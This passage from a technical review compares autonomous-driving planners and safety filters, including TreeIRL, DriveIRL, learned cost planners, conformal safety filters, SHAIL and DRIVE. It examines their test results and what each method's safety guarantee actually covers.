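In car following, DriveIRL needed a takeover every 2.6 miles and TreeIRL needed none in 268. Only this category supports the paper's claim that TreeIRL is close to two orders of magnitude safer on the road than DriveIRL. Even here, 268 miles without a failure is consistent with a true rate of one every 90 miles, which would be a 35-fold improvement. Takeovers at traffic lights were about 8 times rarer with TreeIRL, and safety takeovers as a whole about 12 times rarer. The results for the three categories exclude most of TreeIRL's 15 takeovers.

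TreeIRL's lead over filtered DriveIRL is much smaller, at 2.6-fold, but probably not due to chance. If both planners had the same takeover rate, TreeIRL would account for 15 or fewer of their 28 takeovers only about 1% of the time. This estimate assumes the two met similar traffic.

The results for comfort are less consistent. The test team noted an uncomfortable moment every 2.4 miles with TreeIRL, every 1.7 miles with DriveIRL and every 1.05 miles with filtered DriveIRL. They also flagged filtered DriveIRL for driving too slowly every 2.8 miles, but TreeIRL only every 134 miles. Tomov and colleagues also used a program to detect mildly uncomfortable braking from the car's motion. It detected only one such event in DriveIRL's 64 miles, compared with one every 16 miles for TreeIRL. This conflicts with their statement that the road results favour TreeIRL on all metrics.

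A takeover reflects the safety driver's judgement. The researchers simulated what would have happened without the takeovers and found that, in a substantial number of cases, there would have been no collision. They argue that takeovers still measure how safe a passenger would feel. That is reasonable, but a 12-fold drop in takeovers is a poor estimate of the drop in crashes.

The driver's knowledge of the planner can also affect the count. In another test Motional describes, a display showed that an experimental planner was not accounting for a cyclist, although the car was stopping correctly. The safety driver then became more cautious around the cyclist. Later analysis found that a backup system had been braking the car.

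The planners also used different programs to process their trajectories. DriveIRL used Lab2Car, which turns a trajectory into a set of limits and computes a new trajectory within them, while the search-based planners used a simpler smoother. In earlier road tests, DriveIRL braked more comfortably with Lab2Car and search alone braked more comfortably with the smoother, so each planner had the program that suited it. But DriveIRL averaged 73 milliseconds per cycle with Lab2Car and 15 with the smoother, and the slowest cycle took 247 milliseconds, in which a car at 15 m/s travels 3.7 m. The road test therefore compares complete systems, and some of the difference in results may be unrelated to how the planners choose trajectories.

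Search alone did badly with Lab2Car because the search treats the car's last command as already carried out. After increasing the braking slightly, the search ran several more times before Lab2Car had finished, and it increased the braking further each time. Lab2Car's next input therefore called for a sudden hard stop.

### What the search cannot consider

TreeIRL cannot change lanes or steer around an obstacle. Adding steering would multiply the number of possible sequences, and Tomov and colleagues expect that a search guided by a simple car-following formula would then need too many iterations. They suggest guiding the search with a learned policy, if it can run fast enough.

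The forecast is a more serious weakness in dense traffic. If it gives a 60% chance that a car in the next lane will stay there and a 40% chance that it will cut in, the search plans as if the car will certainly stay. The forecast also does not change with the ego vehicle's actions. The simulated car does the same thing whether the ego vehicle slows to let it in or closes the gap to keep it out.

Motional's engineers developed both DriveIRL and TreeIRL and ran the comparison, and the 268-mile test was short. The company's safety assessment reports more than 2 million autonomous miles without an at-fault incident, over several generations of vehicles. Broderick (2026), in *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*, reported that Motional began fully driverless rides for Uber customers there in December 2026. That service provides no direct evidence about TreeIRL,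 whose road tests all had a safety driver. Two months before the TreeIRL paper appeared, Major (2025), in *How Motional is Accelerating Scale, Affordability and Safety with Large Driving Models*, described a move to larger learned models combined with established safety backups.

### Learning costs over trajectories the car can reach

Other groups have since applied search and learned scores to end-to-end planners, which go straight from camera images to a planned path. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) starts from an existing planner's proposals and searches for better ones under a learned score. The scorer needs labels for whole trajectories, which take a lot of resources to produce. *DriveTTO* (2026) also adds to an existing planner's proposals by searching while the car drives, and it includes an explicit decision about when to replace the current plan.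 With a single scorer, it improved all six planners tested.

Tomov and colleagues suggested replacing their hand-written costs with learned ones and considering several forecasts at once. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues, October 2026) presents an end-to-end planner that does both, but it samples randomly instead of searching a tree. Earlier planners of this kind learned a cost for every cell of a map around the car, including many cells that the car could not reach in time. The new planner samples 512 sequences of acceleration and turning rate, computes where each would take the car over three seconds, and learns costs only for those trajectories.

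The sampled trajectories form 16 groups with similar final speeds and changes of direction. A network predicts six possible futures for the surrounding traffic, each with a probability. It then gives every trajectory a cost between 0 and 100 for each future and time step. To be cautious about immediate actions while keeping later options open, the planner uses the highest cost in any future for the first second and the probability-weighted average after that. Suppose a trajectory has a cost of 10 if the neighbouring car stays in its lane, which has a probability of 90%, and 90 if the car cuts in. Its cost is then 90 during the first second and $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 90 = 18$ afterwards.

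Using the worst case for all three seconds was not safer. Its collision rate on nuScenes, a public benchmark of recorded city driving, was 0.19%, compared with 0.07% for the mixed rule and 0.17% for probability weighting throughout.

Within each group, the planner averages the control sequences, giving more weight to those with lower costs, and then selects the group with the lowest cost. The car can drive the averaged trajectory, but the planner does not check it for collisions or compute its cost. When Abouelazm and colleagues scored the averaged trajectories directly, the collision rate rose from 0.07% to 0.15%.

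### Relation to inverse reinforcement learning

Part of the training closely resembles DriveIRL's. The planner converts the group costs into probabilities with the same exponential formula as maximum entropy IRL and learns to give a high probability to the candidate closest to the human's path.

A second training objective adds information about crashes, which the demonstrations lack. Let $C^*$ be the cost of the human's trajectory and $C_i$ that of a sampled one. The loss is

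$$\max(0,\ C^* - C_i + m_i)$$

where the margin $m_i$ grows with the distance from the human's path and rises sharply if the trajectory hits something or leaves the road. Suppose the human's trajectory costs 20 and a sampled trajectory costs 30. If the sampled one is safe and has a margin of 5, the loss is zero. If it runs very close to the human's path but clips a parked car, and its margin is 50, the loss is 40 and training raises its cost.

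Abbeel and Ng's algorithm also uses a margin, but its only information about driving comes from the demonstrations. Here the engineer decides how bad collisions are, so the learned cost is no longer an estimate of what the human drivers wanted. Including collisions in the margin does make the planner safer. With a margin based on distance alone, the collision rate on nuScenes was 0.20%, nearly three times the rate with collisions included.

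### Results on recorded drives

Abouelazm and colleagues also tested the planner, without further training, on 2.6 hours of driving that their research car recorded in Germany. SparseDrive-S predicts paths directly and processes camera images with the same basic design as the new planner. ST-P3 is an older planner that learns costs for map cells. Alpamayo 1.5 is a driving model with 10 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the new planner. Distances are measured from the human's path, and both distances and collision rates are averaged over one, two and three seconds.

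| Planner | nuScenes: distance | nuScenes: collisions | Germany: distance | Germany: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 2.11 m | 0.71% | | |
| SparseDrive-S | 0.61 m | 0.08% | 4.22 m | 2.73% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | | | 1.48 m | 0.87% |
| Costs over reachable trajectories | 0.71 m | 0.07% | 2.31 m | 0.68% |

On nuScenes, the new planner is far better than the older cost-based one but collides about as often as SparseDrive-S. Its advantage is clearer in the German results. Alpamayo stayed closer to the human's path but collided slightly more often, and it took 1.9 seconds per plan compared with 0.1. It also used only one camera, while the other two planners used six.

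The learned costs transferred less well than the collision rate suggests. The learned cost was higher for the unsafe candidate than for the safe one in 86% of comparisons on nuScenes and 63% on the German recordings; guessing would give 50%. When Abouelazm and colleagues put two older cost-training objectives into the same planner, the German collision rates were 0.83% and 0.84%, so most of the improvement over SparseDrive-S probably comes from parts of the design other than the cost-training objective.

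In all of these tests, each plan started from a state the human driver had reached, and the car never followed the plan, so the tests don't measure compounding error. By contrast, TreeIRL drove from states its own actions had led to, both in simulation and on the road.

An engineer can also add a rule after training. If an external signal indicates a red light, the planner raises the cost of any time step inside the junction towards the maximum of 100. Abouelazm and colleagues show one scene in which all of SparseDrive's proposals ran the light, while their planner produced candidates that stopped.

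The added rule is still a cost, and other costs can outweigh it because the planner averages costs over the whole trajectory. Suppose a plan has six half-second steps. One trajectory runs the light, entering the junction only at the last step, where the rule raises its cost to 100. It costs 10 at each of the other five steps, so its average is 25. Another trajectory stops at the light but costs 30 at every step, perhaps because it brakes hard. The planner therefore gives more weight to the trajectory that runs the light.

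## How the methods are classified and what each guarantees

The protection a safety rule provides depends on how the planner enforces it. The planner of Abouelazm and colleagues penalizes running a red light, but other terms in its objective can outweigh the penalty. A filter with the same rule would reject every path that runs the light. Several published classifications sort methods by such differences, but each covers only some of the factors that determine the guarantee.

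### Published classifications

Fischer and colleagues distinguish penalties for collisions, filters that remove unsafe actions only at execution, and constraints that also apply during learning. Geiger and Straehle classify imitation methods in much the same way. They separate penalties added to the imitation loss from constraints built into the policy, and safety layers used only at test time from those also used in training. They put methods that limit the risk of imitating badly in a separate group, because those methods have no safety rule of their own and so would allow a car to copy a reckless driver perfectly.

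Both classifications take the constraint as known. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, instead classify methods that infer it. The simplest, such as Scobee and Sastry's, assume that every action has one certain outcome, that there are plenty of demonstrations, that the reward is known and that all demonstrators obey the same rule. Other methods relax these assumptions:

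- If outcomes are random, even a sensible action can lead to a forbidden state. One method allows an action as long as the probability of entering each forbidden state stays below a threshold. With a threshold of 2%, it would allow a manoeuvre that ends too close to another car 1% of the time.
- If demonstrations are scarce, a program can infer a probability distribution over constraints, as VICRL does, or generate extra trajectories to train on. Offline methods learn from a fixed dataset without a simulator.
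- If the reward is also unknown, a program can infer reward and constraint together, but infinitely many combinations explain the same driving.
- If the recordings come from different kinds of driver, one method sorts them by type and infers a separate constraint for each. In principle, it could give cars and trucks different braking distances.

The survey's categories describe what makes a constraint hard to infer, but not how the car then uses it. For example, the same inferred speed limit could serve as a penalty during training or as a filter on the car's actions while it drives.

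### Four questions about each method

Together, the classifications suggest four questions about a method's safety constraint. Did an engineer supply it, or did a program infer it? Does it act on the training loss, the reward, the set of actions or finished trajectories? Does it apply in training, at run time or both? Must it hold always or only on average?

The table lists the answers to these questions for the main methods in the earlier sections. Barrier functions have two rows because S-AIRL and SECURE use them differently.

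| Method | Constraint | Acts on | Applies | Must hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe lane changes (Fischer and colleagues) | Given | Action set | Training and run time | Always |
| FAGIL (Geiger and Straehle) | Given | Action set | Training and run time | Always |
| S-AIRL (Li and colleagues) | Given | Reward | Training | No fixed limit |
| SECURE (Yang and colleagues) | Inferred from labelled states | Action set | Run time | Always |
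| Ranked rules (Andrews and colleagues) | Given | Loss | Training | Always, for the higher rule |
| Soft constraints from highD (Gaurav and colleagues) | Inferred | Reward, as an adjustable penalty | Training | On average |
| Constraints for different vehicles (Qadri and colleagues) | Inferred | Reward or action set, depending on use | Training or run time | Always |
| DriveIRL (Phan-Minh and colleagues) | Given | Finished trajectories | Training and run time | Always |
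| TreeIRL (Tomov and colleagues) | Given | Reward for the search | Run time | No fixed limit |

The last column gives each method's safety requirement, which the car may not always meet. The ranked rules must hold in every recorded state, but no program checks them while the car is on the road. SECURE checks every action against a learned barrier, but the barrier can be wrong.

### What each class can guarantee

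A crash penalty limits how often the best possible policy crashes, but it guarantees nothing about a trained policy. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points per crash and, before penalties, no policy can score more than 5 points above one that never crashes. The best policy then crashes in at most 5/1,000, or 0.5%, of drives, because any more crashes would lose it more points than it could gain. But nobody can show that a trained neural network is the best policy. On highD, policies trained with collision penalties crashed or left the road in 11–22% of drives.

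Converting a learned penalty into a constraint afterwards is also difficult. Ordinary IRL can recover the penalty that explains why drivers gave up reward, but this penalty is the safety cost multiplied by an unknown weight. A penalty of 2 points could be a cost of 1 with a weight of 2, or a cost of 0.1 with a weight of 20. Under a budget of 0.1 per drive, the first cost allows one such event in ten drives and the second allows one in every drive. Liu and colleagues point out in their survey that finding the right weight is equivalent to solving the original constrained problem, so learning the penalty first may save no work.

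An expected constraint supports a claim about average safety, not about the safety of any particular drive. The claim holds only if the policy stays within the constraint's limit and the traffic on the road resembles the traffic in which the engineer measured the average. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026), a study of lane changes, notes that such constraints may not prevent individual dangerous actions early in training, before the program has learned to estimate danger reliably.

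Some methods set stricter limits, either on the expected cost at each time step or on the average cost of only the worst drives. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) notes that these limits generally still permit failures in individual drives.

A correct filter keeps the car out of the failure set at every step, as long as the filter's model is right. Training alone can give a similar guarantee if someone can bound the policy's errors. Andrews and colleagues cite a 2022 method by Ryan Cosner, Yisong Yue and Aaron Ames that uses barrier functions to transfer a safety guarantee from an expert controller to a network that imitates it.

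For example, suppose an expert always satisfies the condition for the car-following barrier $h = g - 1.5v$ with $\alpha = 0.5$, and the network never accelerates more than 0.2 m/s² harder than the condition allows. The error lowers the rate of change of $h$ by at most $1.5 \times 0.2 = 0.3$ m/s, so $h$ can fall no lower than $-0.3/0.5 = -0.6$ m, and the gap is at most 0.6 m shorter than the 1.5-second rule requires. However, the error bound must hold in every state the car reaches, and behaviour cloning does not bound the error once the car drifts away from the recordings.

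The strongest guarantee for a learned filter or constraint is often statistical. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues give an inferred constraint a confidence level, the probability that the constraint is strict enough. Adaptive conformal inference, described below, controls how often a filter overestimates safety, but neither method gives the probability that a drive will be safe.

### What a filter takes for granted

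A claim that the car stays safe at every step depends on perception, vehicle dynamics, limits on other drivers' behavior, a safe starting state and an available fallback. The three methods with hand-written filters handle these conditions differently.

| Assumption | Safe lane changes | FAGIL | DriveIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | The simulator gives exact positions and speeds within 80 m | Recorded positions are exact | Sensors measure the gap and both speeds correctly |
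| Vehicle dynamics | Lower-level controllers carry out each manoeuvre as planned | Chosen accelerations take effect exactly | The car follows the candidate and can brake as tested |
| Other drivers | Nobody cuts in so closely that lane keeping becomes unsafe | Nobody exceeds fixed speeds and accelerations, and cars behind pose no danger | The car ahead brakes at 3.5 m/s² or less, and nobody cuts in too closely |
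| Safe start | Lane keeping is safe | At least one action is safe | At least one candidate passes |
| Fallback | Keep the lane | Stored emergency manoeuvre | Candidate that brakes at 5 m/s² |

Each assumption can fail on its own. In Fischer and colleagues' simulation, the ego vehicle detects other cars only within 80 m. If it detects no car in one of the positions around it, the state contains an imaginary car there, 80 m away and travelling at the ego vehicle's speed. The state therefore represents a parked car 90 m ahead as a moving car 80 m ahead. This does little harm at the simulation's speed limit of 24 m/s, because stopping within 80 m requires braking at only 3.6 m/s². At 40 m/s, it would require 10 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage.

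Geiger and Straehle model forward and sideways motion as independent, so a simulated car can move sideways even when it is barely rolling forward, which a real car cannot do. This matters less at motorway speeds, but near a standstill the safety check could approve a physically impossible evasive manoeuvre. Their general theory allows for uncertain dynamics by treating the uncertainty like the unknown actions of other drivers, which would make the check more cautious.

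To make the filter less restrictive, Geiger and Straehle suggest using Mobileye's rules, which assume more reasonable behaviour from other drivers.

### Why a perfect filter costs no performance in the long run

Oh and colleagues proved that a filter need not make a policy worse at its task if the filter is also used during training. Their theorem concerns reinforcement learning with a known reward.

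Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest safe set, and call an action safe if every possible next state lies in $\Omega^*$, however improbable that state is. With $\mathcal{A}(s)$ as the set of safe actions, a perfect filter $\phi$ satisfies two conditions:

$$\phi(s,a) \in \mathcal{A}(s) \ \text{ for every } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \ \text{ if } a \in \mathcal{A}(s)$$

The filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and never changes a safe action. The theorem holds no matter which safe replacement the filter picks.

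During training, the policy proposes $a$, the car carries out $\phi(s,a)$, and the policy receives the reward for what the car did. The best value that a policy can reach in this filtered environment satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\Big\{ r\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] \Big\} = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}(s)}\Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] \Big\}$$

The two maxima are equal because the proposal can be any action, and the executed action can then be any safe action but no unsafe one. The right-hand side is also the equation for the best policy that never leaves the safe set. With a discount factor below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the best filtered policy and the best safe policy have the same value. If training comes within a small margin of the best filtered value, the car is within the same margin of the best safe value when it drives with the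 same filter.

In the earlier two-route example, filtered training teaches the policy to take route B, which earns 6 points, the most any safe policy can earn. The theorem does not guarantee the 10 points that an unsafe policy could earn.

The theorem requires every training drive to start in $\Omega^*$. The rewards must be bounded, and the rewards, the transition probabilities and the filter must not change over time. The learning algorithm must also converge in ordinary problems of this kind. In practice, a perfect filter is the hardest condition to meet.

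If a filter also blocks some safe actions, as FAGIL's grid does, the car can still be safe, but the policy can be no better than the best one the filter allows.

In traffic, $\Omega^*$ also depends on which events have nonzero probability in the model. A state lies outside $\Omega^*$ if the model assigns even a one-in-a-billion chance to another driver swerving into the ego vehicle and leaving it no escape. Unless the model limits what other drivers can do, a busy road might have no safe states, and the theorem would then guarantee nothing there.

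Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a small simulated robot car with two tasks, driving to a goal and circling quickly inside walls. One of their filters simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback, and allows the action only if the robot then nearly stops without a failure. With this filter, the robot had no safety violations in five training runs per task, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of both an unfiltered policy and one trained with an expected constraint. A second filter, which relied directly on a network's estimate of safety, had some violations, but fewer than either comparison method.

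The robot was safe at a standstill because the walls and obstacles were fixed, but a car that stops on a motorway can still be hit. Training the fallback separately took two million steps, compared with 100,000–150,000 for each task. The count of zero violations excludes that earlier training, in which the robot presumably failed many times.

The theorem does not cover how fast a policy learns. In the circling task, the filter that simulated the fallback sped up learning, probably because the robot spent less time driving into walls. The filter made little difference in the goal task.

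### Why filters added only at test time can still do harm

Geiger and Straehle found that adding a safety layer only at test time can make imitation error grow with the square of the drive's length. The theorem of Oh and colleagues is consistent with this finding because it requires the filter during training as well. In Geiger and Straehle's example of the car stuck on the hard shoulder, training with the layer could have taught the imitator to return, or to avoid the mistake that led there.

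However, the optimality result applies only partly to imitation. The theorem assumes a fixed reward, but in adversarial imitation the reward comes from a classifier that changes throughout training. The theorem therefore covers training the policy against any one classifier, but not the alternation between policy and classifier updates. Ordinary behaviour cloning has no simulated environment in which a filter could act, so the cloned policy is first exposed to the filter's corrections on the road, unless the engineer collects new demonstrations with the filter switched on.

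People also drive in ways that a filter would block. Geiger and Straehle expect test-time filters to be at an even larger disadvantage if demonstrators sometimes drive unsafely.

Perfect safety may not be desirable in traffic simulation. Geiger and Straehle note that constraints can make simulated drivers unrealistically safe, but that drivers trained by imitation without constraints can crash far too often.

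### Adjusting a learned filter as the car drives

Computing the largest safe set exactly is rarely feasible for a system that relies on camera images. Engineers can instead train a network to estimate a safety value $Q(s,a)$, which is positive if a fallback policy could still avoid failure after action $a$ in state $s$. A safety filter lets the main policy drive while the estimate stays above a fixed threshold, and otherwise hands control to the fallback. If the network overestimates safety in unfamiliar states, the handover can come too late.

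Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, presented a filter called ACoFi that adjusts the threshold to the network's recent errors. One step after each action, the program uses the new observation to calculate an updated safety value. If the original estimate was higher, the difference is recorded as an overestimate, and otherwise the program records zero. A margin $q_t$ is then set so that a chosen share of past overestimates lie below it. Apart from a correction for discounting, the main policy may act only if

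$$Q(s_t,a_t) - q_t \ge \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the lowest acceptable safety value. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.1$, and 80% of past overestimates were at most 0.5. An action with an estimated value of 0.7 passes, since $0.7 - 0.5 = 0.2$. An action with a value of 0.55 fails, although a fixed threshold of 0.1 would have let it through.

Ordinary conformal prediction would calculate such a margin once from a calibration dataset. Its guarantee requires that the order of the data make no difference, which is not true of successive moments in a drive. Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, keeps changing the margin instead:

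$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate and $\lambda$ is the learning rate. The error $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest overestimate exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. The next margin covers a fraction $1-\alpha_{t+1}$ of past overestimates.

With $\alpha = 0.2$, $\lambda = 0.05$ and a current $\alpha_t$ of 0.20, an error lowers $\alpha_t$ to 0.16, so the next margin covers 84% of past overestimates instead of 80%. A step without an error raises $\alpha_t$ by only 0.01. One error therefore balances four correct steps, which keeps the long-run error rate at 20%. After $T$ steps, the observed rate differs from the target by at most

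$$\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\} + \lambda}{\lambda T}$$

where $\alpha_1$ is the starting value. If $\alpha_1$ is also 0.2, the difference is at most 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 steps. After 200 steps, or 20 seconds at ten decisions a second, it can be 8.5 points, so the bound allows errors in up to 57 of the 200 steps.

Lowering the target helps little on a short drive. With $\alpha$ and $\alpha_1$ both at 0.001, the bound still allows errors in about 21 of 200 steps. It takes about 21,000 steps, or 35 minutes, for the permitted difference to shrink to 0.001.

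### Why the error rate is not a crash rate

Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee soft. It limits the share of steps with errors over a long period, so the errors can still cluster in one emergency. Two seconds of consecutive errors can cause a crash, yet they make up only 0.2% of a 10,000-step drive.

The presence or absence of an error also doesn't establish whether the car is safe. The program compares one estimate from the network with a later value that depends partly on the same network. If the network overlooks an obstacle at both steps, the program records no error. The method does not certify the fallback, which is only the safest policy the network has learned.

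After too many errors, the program makes the margin infinite and switches to the fallback. An infinite margin can never be too small, so these steps count as correct and lower the average error rate, even though the estimates may not have improved. Since the guarantee covers all steps, the error rate while the main policy is driving can be higher than the average. If the main policy drives half the time, the error rate can be 20% over all steps but 40% over the steps it drives.

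In tests, ACoFi's adaptive margin still improved on a fixed threshold. Huriot and colleagues first simulated a car steering around two obstacles, without demonstrations or other traffic. Over 16 runs of about 600 steps, the estimated safety value fell below the limit in an average of 1.2 steps per run with the fixed threshold and in none with ACoFi. When random disturbances affected both speed and steering, the averages were 3.4 steps with the fixed threshold and 2.4 with ACoFi.

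The second test used camera images of a robot car among fixed and movable obstacles, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps for each method. The columns give averages per run, and a step again counts as unsafe if its estimated safety value is too low.

| Method | Unsafe steps | Steps under the fallback | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287.2 | | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
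| ACoFi, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| ACoFi, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

With a target of 0.1, ACoFi had one seventh as many unsafe steps as the fixed-threshold filter but reached about 30% fewer goals. Filtering itself reduced the number of goals reached by more than this, since the unfiltered policy reached five to seven times as many as the filtered ones. Oh and colleagues' theorem does not rule out such a loss, because these filters were imperfect and the main policy had trained without them.

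## Performance across traffic density, road types and sudden cut-ins

Oh et al. and Huriot et al. tested their filters around obstacles but not other drivers. On a road, other drivers determine how many safe actions a car has, so a planner that works on a quiet motorway can fail in a traffic jam or at a junction.

### How traffic changes the safe set

Dense traffic leaves fewer safe actions. Suppose a lane change requires 35 m of free space in the next lane. If cars are spread at random with an average spacing of $d$ metres, that space is free with probability $e^{-35/d}$. With one car every 100 m, the probability is 70% for one lane and about 50% for both lanes beside a car in the middle lane. With one car every 33 m, it falls to 35% for one lane and 12% for both. These are the widest and narrowest spacings in Fischer and colleagues' SUMO tests.

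When only one action is safe, the learned reward has no influence on what the car does. Dense traffic leaves fewer safe actions, so a test there mostly measures the constraint. The reward's effect is easier to measure in light traffic.

At a junction, the safe set depends on what other drivers intend. Suppose the ego vehicle approaches another car's path at 10 m/s and needs 10 m to stop. The ego vehicle can safely continue from any distance if the other driver is going to wait, but must start braking at least 10 m before the path if the other driver is going to pull out. A filter that allows for both possibilities has to slow the ego vehicle until the other driver's intention is clear.

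A cut-in can put the ego vehicle outside its safe set through no action of its own. With the braking limits of the earlier examples, 5 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 8 m/s² for the car ahead, the gap must exceed $v^2/10 - v_f^2/16$, or 15 m when both travel at 20 m/s. If a car cuts in 10 m ahead and then holds its speed, how quickly the ego vehicle returns to the safe set depends on how hard it brakes.

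| Speed of the car that cuts in | Ego brakes at 5 m/s² | Ego brakes at 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 0.25 s | 0.6 s |
| 15 m/s | 1.1 s | 3.2 s |

Until then, no action is safe against every move the other driver could make, so a filter alone cannot determine which action to take. In replayed Las Vegas traffic, the planners that Tomov and colleagues compared collided in 16–34% of cut-ins but in only about 1% of all scenes.

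### SHAIL at a roundabout

SHAIL, the hierarchical method of Jamgochian and colleagues, chooses among short manoeuvres. Each manoeuvre, or option, consists of a target speed and a time at which to reach it, and a simple controller holds the constant acceleration required. A safety predictor checks whether the option would lead to a collision if all the other cars kept their present velocity. The probability of choosing option $o$ in state $s$ is

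$$\pi(o \mid s) \propto p_{\text{safe}}(s,o)\,\psi(o \mid s)$$

where $\psi$ is a learned preference and $p_{\text{safe}}$ is 1 or 0 in the tests. If three options have preferences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is unsafe, the policy chooses the others with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The program repeats the check while the option runs and chooses again if it has become unsafe. The hardest braking option always stays on the list, even when the predictor expects a collision.

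Training uses adversarial imitation. A classifier compares individual states and accelerations with those of human drivers, and an option's reward is the discounted sum of the classifier's scores while the option ran. The recordings therefore don't need labels for the manoeuvre the human was performing.

The human driving data comes from five recordings of one American roundabout in the public Interaction dataset, with more than 750 vehicle tracks. The ego vehicle follows its recorded path, so the policy controls only its speed. The other cars repeat their recorded motion but brake if they are about to cause a collision that would not be the ego vehicle's fault.

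Jamgochian and colleagues ran two tests. In the first, they trained and tested on the same recording. In the second, they trained on four recordings and tested on the fifth. Each cell below gives the result of the first test, then the second. Position error is the distance from the human driver's position after ten seconds.

| Method | Drives with a collision | Position error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent driver model | 33.8% / 43.7% | 19.2 / 21.0 |
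| Behaviour cloning | 54.7% / 59.6% | 22.0 / 22.5 |
| Adversarial imitation (GAIL) | 31.7% / 48.4% | 14.9 / 14.7 |
| SHAIL without safety checks | 47.0% / 60.1% | 18.3 / 21.1 |
| SHAIL | 22.3% / 35.6% | 14.7 / 18.1 |

SHAIL has the fewest collisions in both tests, but it still crashes in more than a fifth of drives. One likely reason is that it predicts the motion of other cars by assuming constant velocity. A car waiting to enter the roundabout has a velocity of zero, so its predicted position doesn't change. If it pulls out at 2 m/s², it has moved 9 m after three seconds and may be in the ego vehicle's lane. Removing options that look dangerous under one forecast is therefore much weaker than keeping the ego vehicle inside a safe set.

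The safety checks help, but the version without them also lacks early termination, so the comparison does not show which of the two matters more. That version's results also varied widely between training runs.

The new recording seems to contain harder traffic. The intelligent driver model does not learn from the data, yet its collision rate rose by 10 points, compared with 13 for SHAIL. Poor generalisation may therefore explain only a small part of SHAIL's increase. SHAIL's advantage over GAIL grew from 9 to 13 points on the new recording, but its advantage over the intelligent driver model shrank from 12 to 8, although Jamgochian and colleagues write that its advantage over the other models grew.

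The realism results are mixed. SHAIL stayed about as close to the human's position as GAIL did on the familiar recording, but not on the new one. Its accelerations were much less human than GAIL's. SHAIL scored about 0.3 in both tests on a measure of the difference between its distribution of accelerations and the human one, where zero means identical, while GAIL scored 0.03 or less. Jamgochian and colleagues attribute this to SHAIL's constant accelerations, which make the driving jerky. They did not test SHAIL on any other road.

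### DRIVE from junctions to a motorway

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVE*, did test on other types of road. Their program infers a rule from human driving at urban junctions and then plans under it. The rule comes from a model of how likely a human driver is to move from one state to the next:

$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t) \propto \exp\big(-\phi(s_t, s_{t+1})\big), \qquad \phi \ge 0$$

A high $\phi$ marks a transition as unlike human driving, and the planner must keep $\phi$ at or below 0.05. Three limits are set by hand: a maximum speed of 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), a maximum acceleration of 5 m/s² and a minimum distance of 10 m from the car in front. An optimisation program searches for the best trajectory within all these limits, for instance the fastest.

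Geng and colleagues trained the planner on 80% of one recording from inD, a drone dataset of junctions. They tested it without retraining on a second inD recording, on roundabouts from rounD and on motorway traffic from highD. Their violation rate is the share of time steps at which the trajectory breaks a rule, so it is not comparable with crashes per drive.

| Violation | inD, training recording | inD, second recording | rounD | highD |
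|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred rule | 0.00% | 0.08% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Speed limit | 3.9% | 5.8% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| Collision | 1.2% | 3.3% | 4.7% | 4.6% |

Geng and colleagues conclude from the first row that the inferred rule generalises. But the three other planners they tested on inD also broke it in at most 0.08% of cases, so the rule may forbid very little. The training formula gives another reason to suspect this. As written, it minimises the sum of $\phi$ over the human transitions and treats everything else as a constant. Setting $\phi$ to zero everywhere would be a perfect solution, and no trajectory could ever break the rule. In a full maximum likelihood calculation, the normalising term would prevent this because it grows when $\phi$ is low everywhere.

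Collisions nearly triple on the second inD recording and are about four times as frequent on the other road types as on the training recording. The paper states that DRIVE has the lowest average violation rate of all the methods, but in its inD results, constrained policy optimisation has a slightly lower rate on both recordings.

The hand-written distance rule also transfers badly. In a separate test with pairs of cars, the planner searched for the fastest trajectory and found none in 6% of cases on inD, 19% on rounD and 16% on highD. This is partly because the rule applies in every direction, so the car cannot pass within 10 m of an oncoming vehicle, even one that keeps to its own lane. On the motorway, the program turns the rule into a boundary across all lanes, which makes overtaking impossible. The only speed limit that Geng and colleagues list is also less than half the average speed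 in highD.

The planner also receives the recorded future path of the car in front, so the test leaves out the main source of danger in car following, which is uncertainty about whether that car will brake.

### Driving in cities the planner has not seen

According to *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026), few studies have tested whether trajectory-generating planners cope with very different scenarios when they drive by themselves. Most of the recent transfer tests used planners without a hard constraint, but these tests show which assumptions of a constraint are likely to fail.

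In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a behaviour clone on human driving in Boston and tested it in simulated Singapore traffic, where people drive on the left. The clone reached its goal in 42% of nine-second episodes. It failed and left the road in 36%, but failed with a collision in only 4%. A clone trained on Singapore driving and tested in Boston failed with a collision in 11% of episodes. In one example, it kept to the left and hit an oncoming car.

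A clone trained on the same amount of Singapore data succeeded in only 55% of episodes there. The change of city therefore accounts for about 13 points of the shortfall, and much of the rest probably comes from cloning with little data.

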